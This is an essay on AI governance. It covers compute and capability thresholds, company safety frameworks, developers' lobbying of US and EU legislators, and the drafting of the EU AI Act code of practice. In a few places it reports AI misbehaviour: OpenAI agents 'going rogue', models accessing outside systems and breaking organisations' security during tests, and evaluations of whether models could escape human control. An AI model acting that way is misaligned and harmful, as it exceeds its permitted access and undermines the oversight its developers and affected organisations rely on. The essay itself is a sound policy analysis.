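Outsiders can also check the figure. One of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs at least 53,000 chip-weeks. A cloud company that rents out that many chips can confirm how much computation its customer used without learning how the model works. The US order's provision on foreign customers depended on this, since cloud companies could hardly have reported which of their customers' models were good at hacking.

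Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers. SB 1047 made this explicit by adding a condition that training cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, a 10^26 run will eventually cost less than that, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without being covered. The cost condition protects smaller companies, but it makes sense only if models become less dangerous as training gets cheaper, and there is no reason to expect that.

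Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should work as an initial filter. A company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine its model properly. The results, possibly compared with capability thresholds, should then determine which safeguards the company needs. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the company could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

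In a 2024 paper, according to Heim and Koessler, the researcher Sara Hooker questioned training compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose and had described the existing rules inaccurately.

This reply works well for models that cross a threshold but aren't dangerous. If the only consequence is a report and some tests, the mistake does little harm, and the regulator can learn from it. The reply works less well for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because the filter doesn't flag them. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and leave part of that problem to other laws. The order tried to address one such case by setting a much lower threshold for biological models.

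Hooker's point about obsolescence is also hard to dismiss. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But regulators also have reasons to raise it, because better algorithms bring smaller developers above any fixed threshold and experience may show that models of a given size are harmless. Heim and Koessler think regulators should update the threshold but admit that the right direction isn't obvious. A regulator would need to know what models of different sizes can do, which it would learn mainly by testing them.

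### The trouble with testing capabilities

Capability thresholds avoid using computation as a proxy, but they require a model to test and someone to interpret the results. In the early frameworks, the developer did most of the testing and interpretation.

Anthropic's procedure shows how much discretion this leaves. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and assess whether the test was too cautious. If it concluded that the test was too cautious and the model was not close to the dangerous level, it could write new tests, update its policy and resume training. This is sensible when a test is badly designed, but the company making that judgement would be the one that wanted to continue training. It could not dispute a compute count such as 3.8 × 10^25 in the same way, although a developer very close to a legal threshold would have some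 room to contest the figure because there is no standard method for counting compute.

Developers also choose the thresholds themselves. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first reviewed OpenAI's document favourably, but later retracted most of the praise and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the finished version. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

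A reassuring test result is also hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. A model may fail a test because the testers used poor prompts or because its safety training makes it refuse. Heim and Koessler thought capability tests were a better proxy for risk than compute, but much harder to carry out, and that their results came too late for use as a first filter.

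Anthropic's later trouble with ambiguous capability thresholds supports the case for basing rules on computation. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. A company can choose to do that, but a regulator that had to prove the model had crossed the threshold would have had a weak case. A less cautious company could have used the same ambiguity to do nothing.

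The best practical argument for having a compute threshold in the law is probably that it can require a developer to look for dangers in a model and report what it finds, without anyone first having to prove that the model is dangerous. The amount of compute can't show whether the model is dangerous.

### Gains that training compute misses

Compute thresholds depend on the assumption that models become more capable mainly through larger training runs. Caputo, writing in early 2025, thought this assumption was already failing. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big runs of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But they were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which do more computation while they work on an answer.

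He acknowledged that people disagreed about whether pretraining had hit a wall, but his objection to the thresholds does not depend on the answer. If developers can also make models more capable through run-time reasoning, a model can become more dangerous with little change in its training compute, even if pretraining still brings gains.

The 405-billion-parameter model shows how far a count of training compute could understate a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better tools, can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would make the model perform like one trained on 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP without those improvements. Yet fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to pretraining compute, and the most they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Adding 14% would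 bring the model's training compute to only 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the US threshold.

The EU anticipated part of this problem. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computation from any activity meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining, partly because the other activities used so little computation and partly because other companies often fine-tune a model repeatedly after its release. The first reason weakens as developers put more compute into later training. But even the EU's broader count would exclude the computation a deployed model does for its users. Caputo thought that covering gains from reasoning would stretch the Act's wording quite far.

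Capability tests have an advantage here, because it does not matter where an ability came from. The schedules for running the tests were more vulnerable. If a developer tracks effective compute by how well a model predicts text, the measure won't change when the model is allowed to reason for longer before it answers.

The drafters clearly knew that models could improve without more training, and the first frameworks had some protection against this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had their quarterly tests, and OpenAI promised to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, its staff discover a much better prompting technique and therefore forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months.

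Later versions relied less on compute. The passages that METR collected in December 2025 show how three developers had changed their schedules:

- Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but measured it by performance on automated tests in risky subjects. It also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, because it had no good way to measure those improvements directly.
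- OpenAI applied its framework to every frontier model it planned to release, and to any AI agent that substantially extended what its systems could do, even if only its own staff used it.
- Google DeepMind assessed each new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind passages do not set a testing interval based on compute. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, and still treated compute as a possible indicator of that increase. In 2026 Anthropic moved further towards a calendar-based schedule by promising to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July, still includes these reports.

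Linking tests to releases makes sense when a model can improve in so many ways, but a thief can steal a dangerous model before its release, and staff may already be using it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did provide for some assessment during development, but a fixed interval gave them less discretion over its timing.

The capability thresholds have lasted better. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the April 2026 update, the framework is still organised around them. The EU now uses both kinds of threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and under the code of practice its developer then defines measurable tiers of risk by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Commission can still decide that the stricter duties apply to a dangerous model below the compute threshold,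 but it first has to discover the danger.

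## What developers asked legislators for, and how they used their own frameworks

How a company used its framework with legislators is also evidence of what it wanted from the framework. It could offer the framework as a model for a statute, as the prototype view predicts, or as proof that voluntary action was enough, as the pre-emption view predicts. It could also cite the framework as evidence of good faith and ask for no law at all.

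### What they wanted before they had frameworks

Several leading developers asked for laws before they had any framework to cite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Asked what he would do, he said he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licences. His written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more cautious and asked the government only to "consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements, according to *AI labs statements on governance*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum.

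OpenAI repeated the idea four weeks later to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) suggested that a developer might need a licence to build a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees might have to assess the risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. OpenAI thought companies could make voluntary commitments before new laws took full effect.

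Anthropic's reply to the same inquiry already had the if-then form of its later policy. In Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), it proposed that governments fund better tests of dangerous capabilities and use them to set a risk threshold. The law would then work like this:

1. Developers would have to test every model against the threshold.
2. If a model fell below it, existing safety standards would probably be enough, and the developer could deploy the model after a compliance check.
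3. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. It could not deploy the model until there was agreement on appropriate safeguards.

Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their governments in advance, and to let outsiders attack a model before its release. It advised governments to build up outside testing before requiring it, because almost everyone with the necessary skills worked for the developers.

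Anthropic made this comment three months before it published its policy, when there were no critics of RSPs to answer, so the comment is better evidence for the prototype view than Anthropic's statements that autumn. Anthropic proposed a capability threshold as a legal rule before it published one for itself. The main difference was that regulators would have reviewed a worrying model under the proposal, whereas Anthropic judged its own test results under the policy.

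Amodei made a similar request on 25 July to the subcommittee that had heard Altman. Anthropic and outside experts had spent six months studying biological misuse. They found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two to three years. Amodei therefore asked for compulsory safety tests overseen by NIST (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Developers would test at regular checkpoints during training, starting with dangers such as biological weapons, and might also measure whether a model could escape human control. Anthropic put versions of these ideas into its own policy eight weeks later.

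The White House had announced its voluntary commitments four days before the hearing, and Amodei treated them as a starting point. He said legislation could go further by requiring every developer to test its models and banning deployment of any that failed. He said this might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told the subcommittee on 12 September that the risks were too important to address "through self-regulation alone", though he said Microsoft tested its models rigorously and had set its own standards (Smith, 2023, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*). He supported Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's outline for a law, in which an independent body would license developers of the most capable models. Licensees might have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities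 and have experts test each model before release. Smith also wanted the data centres that run such models to be licensed. Microsoft is one of the largest operators of data centres, so it would have been well placed to get a licence.

Google disagreed with the licensing proposals. It told NTIA that existing regulators in fields such as finance and health care should oversee AI, with an agency like NIST advising them, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", according to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out a weakness in relying on NIST, which lacks the authority to enforce rules.

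Google published its framework later than Anthropic and OpenAI, though it would have had the most obvious reason to hurry if companies were writing frameworks to avoid a licensing agency. The delay is slight evidence against that motive, but three companies are too few to show much, and Google may have needed longer to agree on a policy because it is a much larger organisation.

The requests for licensing are also easy to overinterpret. None of these companies was commenting on a finished bill, and Smith noted that many important details were still open. A licensing system could also protect companies that already had successful models, particularly if it applied only to more capable models. Amodei's testimony is harder to dismiss because he told senators that the rules his company was requesting might slow down the whole industry, which a company that only wanted to look cooperative had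 no need to say.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI used their frameworks

Anthropic kept asking for laws after it had its own policy. At Bletchley, Amodei offered RSPs as a basis for government testing and auditing. Almost two years later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 because it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example.

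Anthropic also argued that, without the law, competition might give developers a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This comes close to saying that voluntary action is not enough. The problem Anthropic described is the same free-rider problem as in the worked example with five developers.

However, SB 53 required much less than Amodei had asked for in 2023. Large developers must publish a framework and report on their risk assessments, and they face penalties for breaking their own commitments, but their models do not have to pass a test set by the government. Anthropic preferred this to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 required, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept expensive new duties. It did ask for somewhat more than the bill contained, including greater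 detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

In March 2024, NTIA was asking about models whose weights anyone can download. In its reply, OpenAI (2024) described its Preparedness Framework at length and recommended something similar for other developers. It said that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, and put safeguards in place before release if the risk was high. OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models, arguing that they were much less likely to be dangerous and that the assessment could take up a substantial part of their budget.

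This would make a reasonable outline for a statute, but OpenAI did not ask for one. It said it strongly supported the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach and wanted any government policy to be flexible.

Nine months earlier, OpenAI had told the same agency that it supported licensing. Between the two submissions, it published its framework and SB 1047 was introduced in California. The pre-emption view would predict this change, but the topics of the inquiries could also explain it. NTIA's first inquiry was about accountability in general and the second was about open weights, so OpenAI had less reason to bring up licensing in the second. It also did not claim that its framework made a law unnecessary.

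OpenAI's February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, cited the company's framework but made no request about legislation. Aleksander Mądry had used his team's work similarly in a December 2023 statement to one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where senators consulted executives and researchers.

Altman's emphasis had also changed by May 2025. He told senators that the US needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier.

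### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in 2026

OpenAI moved back towards supporting regulation in the summer of 2026. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on laws several states had already enacted. At the end of July, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman now supported legislation to slow AI development, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then asked California to add rules to SB 53.

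Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the clearest statement on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he wrote that AI systems' growing role in developing AI "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules (Lehane, 2026). His post and OpenAI's two replies to NTIA show how far the company's position had moved.

| | June 2023 | March 2024 | September 2026 |
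|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Registration and licensing | Support for a voluntary approach | Mandatory national rules |
| Who should be covered | Developers of future, more capable models | Developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model | The few well-resourced developers of the most capable systems |
| Outside assessment | Increasingly valuable, but with open questions about who should do it and by what standard | Government should help to develop tests | A legal requirement |
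| OpenAI's own framework | Did not exist | Described at length as a useful approach | Cited as requiring OpenAI to slow or stop if a risk is unacceptable |

In all three documents, OpenAI wanted to exempt small developers from the rules. Its view on whether the rules should be legally binding changed twice. In 2026 it partly returned to its 2023 position, but Lehane did not ask for a licensing agency. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and agreed standards for when development should slow or stop.

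Lehane also treated the company frameworks as part of the problem. He wrote that frontier developers largely set their own rules and that public standards would replace this "fragmented system of private governance". He still cited the Preparedness Framework as a reason to trust OpenAI until then.

OpenAI said it was supporting bills it had not endorsed before because AI capabilities had recently jumped. It may also have had other reasons. Several developers' models had accessed outside systems during tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted. An expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention in California.

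OpenAI made one unusually specific request, that companies be required to notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development or testing, if the model had then accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This rule would apply to OpenAI's own incidents, so the request carries more weight than a general call for regulation. But OpenAI made it in 2026, after several such incidents, so it is weak evidence of why the company wrote a framework in 2023.

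### How often each use occurs

The table lists eleven statements by developers or their executives, with the main request in each.

| Date | Speaker | Forum | Request | Own framework cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | US Senate subcommittee | "licensing or registration requirements" | None yet |
| June 2023 | Anthropic | NTIA | "Mandate external red teaming before model release" | None yet |
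| 12 June 2023 | OpenAI | NTIA | "registration and licensing requirements" for the most capable future models | None yet |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | US Senate subcommittee | New models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" | None yet |
| 12 September 2023 | Smith, Microsoft | US Senate subcommittee | "a licensing regime" for developers of frontier models | None yet |
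| 1 November 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | Bletchley summit | "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes" | Yes, as a model for law |
| 27 March 2024 | OpenAI | NTIA | No statute; supports a "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" | Yes, alongside support for voluntary action |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Progress report before the Paris summit | None | Yes, as evidence of good faith |
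| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | Public statement on SB 53 | "We encourage California to pass it" | Yes, as a model for law |
| 15 July 2026 | Lehane, OpenAI | Company website | A national framework and, until then, state "laws that mirror one another" | No |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane, OpenAI | Company website | "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" | Yes, as evidence of good faith alongside a request for law |

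Five of the eleven statements came before the company had a framework. In two of the other six, Anthropic uses its framework as a model for a statute. OpenAI's reply of March 2024 comes close to using its framework as proof that voluntary action is enough. Another statement cites the company's framework as evidence of good faith but makes no legal request. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI uses its framework to vouch for the company while asking for a law. Its July post does not cite the framework.

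These figures call for caution because they come from a convenience sample of statements that were readily available in the original. Six statements are from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, one from Microsoft, and none from Google or Meta. The sample also leaves out the companies' letters on SB 1047 and their lobbying on the EU's AI Act, where they were responding to actual legal text.

The table also omits two other sets of documents that would probably change the count. Anthropic's 2024 policy papers on third-party testing and targeted regulation would probably add examples of frameworks as models for law. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent comments to the federal government that included requests for federal law to override state law. Those comments are more likely than most of the documents in the table to contain a claim that voluntary action is enough.

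None of the eleven statements says outright that a framework makes legislation unnecessary. This is weak evidence against the pre-emption view, because a company has little reason to say so in public when it can describe its framework, praise a voluntary approach and leave legislators to draw the conclusion. The difference between the two companies is more informative. Anthropic asked for compulsory tests before it had a policy and later offered the policy as a model, while OpenAI became less interested in binding rules for a time after publishing its framework, so a single motive probably does not explain both documents.

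### Asking for one national law

US federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption, which is different from pre-emptive self-regulation. The effect on developers would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A national requirement for tests and audits would replace several sets of duties with one. If Congress only removed the state laws, little would be left except the companies' own frameworks, which is what a company trying to avoid regulation would want.

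Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would prefer national rules. Anthropic thought federal law would be better than a patchwork of state regulations, but endorsed SB 53 because AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argued that US developers should not face different rules in every state and that Congress should set national standards.

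In July 2026, OpenAI proposed that states pass similar laws until they had created a national standard in practice, which would make it easier for Congress to adopt one. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this "reverse federalism". He did not ask Congress to override existing state laws, but he wanted states to leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

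Lehane also wanted to limit how much states required. He listed three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that going further risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would be hard to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety. OpenAI had published a framework since 2023, so the first element would have required little new work from it, although compulsory audits would have required some.

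By September, OpenAI was willing to go beyond this list. Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one that would require sellers of synthetic genes, or of the machines that make them, to follow federal screening standards. He also said that making state laws more alike should not mean freezing their requirements. Congress had still not passed a national framework, so neither company had yet had to decide which state rules to give up in exchange for one.

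## How EU negotiations turned company frameworks into a legal duty

Developers' lobbying in Brussels is easier to interpret than their general calls for regulation because it concerned the wording of an actual law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, so software that screens job applicants was "high-risk" and a spam filter was not. This worked badly for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know what every customer will do with them. The EU had to decide whether the duties should fall on the developer of such a model or on the company that used it for something risky.

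### OpenAI's case for its own safeguards

OpenAI wanted the AI Act's obligations to fall on the user of the model. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the company's lobbying, using documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised concerns that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

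The white paper also described OpenAI's safeguards, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals and tools for detecting AI-made images. It called this approach "industry-leading" and, in the same passage, objected to wording that might classify all of the company's general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought OpenAI was asking officials to trust it to regulate itself.

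Of all the documents, this comes closest to showing a developer offering voluntary safeguards as a reason for lighter legal treatment. It does support the pre-emption view, but OpenAI wrote it fifteen months before its Preparedness Framework, and the safeguards were mostly ordinary rules about content. According to Perrigo's source at the Commission, OpenAI's staff did not explicitly ask for lighter rules in return for their efforts when they met officials in June.

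OpenAI got much of what it wanted. It had asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include it. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for risky purposes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved alone.

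### What Parliament asked for in June 2023

Parliament dropped the idea that general-purpose systems are inherently high-risk and gave their developers a separate set of duties. The official summary of the vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records 499 votes in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions. Under the European Parliament's new Article 28b, the developer of any "foundation model" would have had to do the following before putting it on the market:

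- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- test the model throughout development and involve independent experts in evaluating it;
- check its training data for bias and suitability;
- reduce the energy the model uses, once there were standards for this;
- write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

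The proposed rules covered models of any size, including open-source ones. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Anthropic published its policy three months later. The policy contains nothing about data quality, energy or democracy, which one would expect it to address if Anthropic had written it to prepare for Parliament's text. Parliament's text had nothing resembling a capability threshold or a rule that a developer must stop training if its security is not ready. Both documents called for testing before release, but so did the White House commitments. Parliament's vote made it much more likely that general-purpose models would face some binding law in Europe, but it offered little guidance on how to write a framework.

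### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments. In October, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed three tiers of rules. The first would impose transparency duties on all foundation models. The second would impose stricter duties on "very capable" models, defined by computing power, and the third would set separate duties for widely used general-purpose systems, defined by their number of users.

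On 24 October, the day of a negotiating session, the European AI Forum, a lobby group for European AI companies, published a joint statement with three developers, including Aleph Alpha of Germany. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) rejected the computing threshold, arguing that the amount of computation has no bearing on a model's risk and that developers could easily get around a fixed number. It also complained about costs and delays.

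However, the companies behind the European AI Forum statement did propose some rules. Every developer would document its model and red-team it internally. Developers that published their models and documentation would have no further duties. Those that kept their models closed would also need regular red-teaming by outside testers approved by an EU office, a system for managing systemic risks, and independent audits after release. That was more outside supervision than any developer had accepted in its own framework, and most of it would have applied to companies like OpenAI. The companies were therefore asking for rules that would burden their competitors more than themselves.

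An agreement on tiers looked likely after that session, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes another proposal two days later, under which only the Commission would enforce certain duties on foundation models. The Commission could demand access to a model to investigate it, and the most powerful models would undergo adversarial evaluations, or red-teaming.

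Three large member states then objected. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and opposed having separate tiers for foundation models. For these models it proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have worked as follows:

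1. Every developer publishes a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities, limits, intended use and test results.
2. A governance body helps write guidelines and may check how developers apply them.
3. Companies report suspected breaches to that body, which makes them public.
4. Nobody is punished at first. If developers repeatedly fail to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU can consider sanctions after studying what went wrong.

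This was the best opportunity anyone had to use the company frameworks to hold off a binding law. Anthropic's policy was two months old, and six companies had just published safety policies for the Bletchley summit. The three governments were arguing against such a law, but they cited none of these policies. Their examples of good industry practice were details that model cards already contained, such as the number of parameters and the results of bias studies. They also pointed to principles that the G7 countries had agreed.

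### Who persuaded the three governments

Social Europe reported that the French developer Mistral had opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer under Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister close to President Macron. It credited O with a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that followed the talks, also singled out Mistral for its loud complaints about compliance costs.

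The large American companies were lobbying too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) found that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its figure is evidence of industry's access to officials but doesn't show that the meetings changed their decisions. Fifteen industry associations, led by CCIA Europe, publicly stated the companies' position. They asked negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose models, which was close to what the three governments wanted.

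The governments' position came partly from lobbying and partly from their wish, stated openly in their paper, for European companies that could compete with American ones. Researchers and civil society groups organised pressure in the opposite direction. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a letter in which they preferred Spain's plan to the voluntary schemes then appearing elsewhere.

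In late November the Commission offered a compromise that would have required developers of the most powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks, although Fortune (2023) had reported that negotiations would probably run into the following year because the compromise was so weak compared with Parliament's demands.

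Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the deal a major victory for the big technology companies and said that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had helped them capture the process. Developers did better than under Parliament's version, because those with most models now have only documentation and copyright duties. But the Act also contains a second tier with binding duties and fines, although the three governments had opposed a second tier and immediate sanctions. The Act kept only the governments' idea of a code, and made it a way of meeting the duties instead of a replacement for them.

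The deal also drew on older sources. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators took substance from Parliament's text, structure from the Council's, and further elements from the EU's laws on digital platforms. One of those laws, the Digital Services Act, already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Legislators could therefore have arrived at a duty to assess and reduce a powerful model's risks without Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy.

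### What the Act requires

Article 51 sets out which models are subject to the stricter duties. A model can qualify through the compute presumption, a finding that it has "high impact capabilities", or a Commission decision that its impact is equivalent. One of the criteria for that decision is reach, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This criterion looks like a remnant of Spain's third tier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is safe enough to be an exception.

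Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Systemic risk in the Act is a broad term that, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), includes negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided they can spread at scale. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much, and it does not mention a safety framework.

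The framework enters the law through Article 56, which requires the Commission's AI Office to help draw up codes of practice for these duties. A developer may rely on the code to show compliance until the EU has adopted formal technical standards. A developer that does not follow the code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. When setting a fine, the Commission considers any commitments the developer made under the code.

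The legal duty is to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and writing a framework is the officially recommended way to do it. A company could comply without one, but it would have to give regulators much of the same information without knowing in advance whether they would accept it.

### How the code changed between drafts

The Commission chose independent experts to write the code, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The experts for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Researchers who had spent years on dangerous-capability testing helped write European rules, much as METR had advised both Anthropic and Senator Scott Wiener. The similarity between the code and the frameworks is therefore evidence for the safety advocates' influence as well as for the prototype view.

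The drafters published a first draft in November 2024 and two more by March 2025, but missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. The developers commented throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU.

The list of risks changed most visibly. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected to this narrowing. It pointed out that the Act also protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and cited case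 law that reserves essential rules for the legislature.

The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but the code gives them more freedom to decide which ones matter. Lobbying may partly explain this freedom. Another reason is that the drafters could borrow methods from the companies' own frameworks, but those had never dealt with discrimination.

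### The code beside the companies' first frameworks

The table compares the final code with the first version of each framework, since those were the earliest models the drafters could have used.

| | Code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | AI Safety Levels | Four ratings, from low to critical | Critical capability levels |
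| What counts as acceptable | Criteria that the company must define and justify, with a safety margin | The safeguards for the model's level are in place | Medium or lower after safeguards for deployment; high or lower for development | Left mostly to case-by-case judgement |
| When to test | In full before release, with lighter tests at trigger points the company chooses | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase, and after major breakthroughs | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
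| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Expert red-teaming of level 3 safeguards | Third-party audits, as often as its advisory group or leaders decide | A promise to explore the idea |
| Who receives reports | The AI Office | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders and the board | A promise to explore when to alert outsiders |

Each measure in the top half of the table was in at least one company framework before the drafters began: tiers based on capabilities, safeguards matched to each tier, safety margins, and tests at set points during development. The code also requires a developer to estimate when its models will reach the next tier, which resembles OpenAI's plan to forecast dangerous capabilities.

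In the code, trigger points are the moments at which a company runs its lighter tests. A company can define them by computing power, time, stage of development or the number of people with access. They serve the same purpose as Anthropic's fourfold interval. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) instead describes them as computing thresholds at which additional legal duties apply, but they are unrelated to the Act's 10^25 threshold.

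Suppose a signatory wants to release a new model on 1 October. It has to finalise its framework by 17 September, two weeks before the release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It then develops scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the risk is acceptable, it can release the model, and it sends the AI Office a report explaining the decision. After that, it reviews the framework at least every twelve months.

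Estimating the probability and severity of harm was one of the main additions. Siméon Campos had complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy did not define how much risk was acceptable, and the early frameworks never corrected this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks.

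Low scores are not surprising, because Campos co-wrote the study and its criteria build on his own proposals. The study also counts written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down. Even so, the results suggest that the drafters did not simply copy the frameworks. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have reached only 54%.

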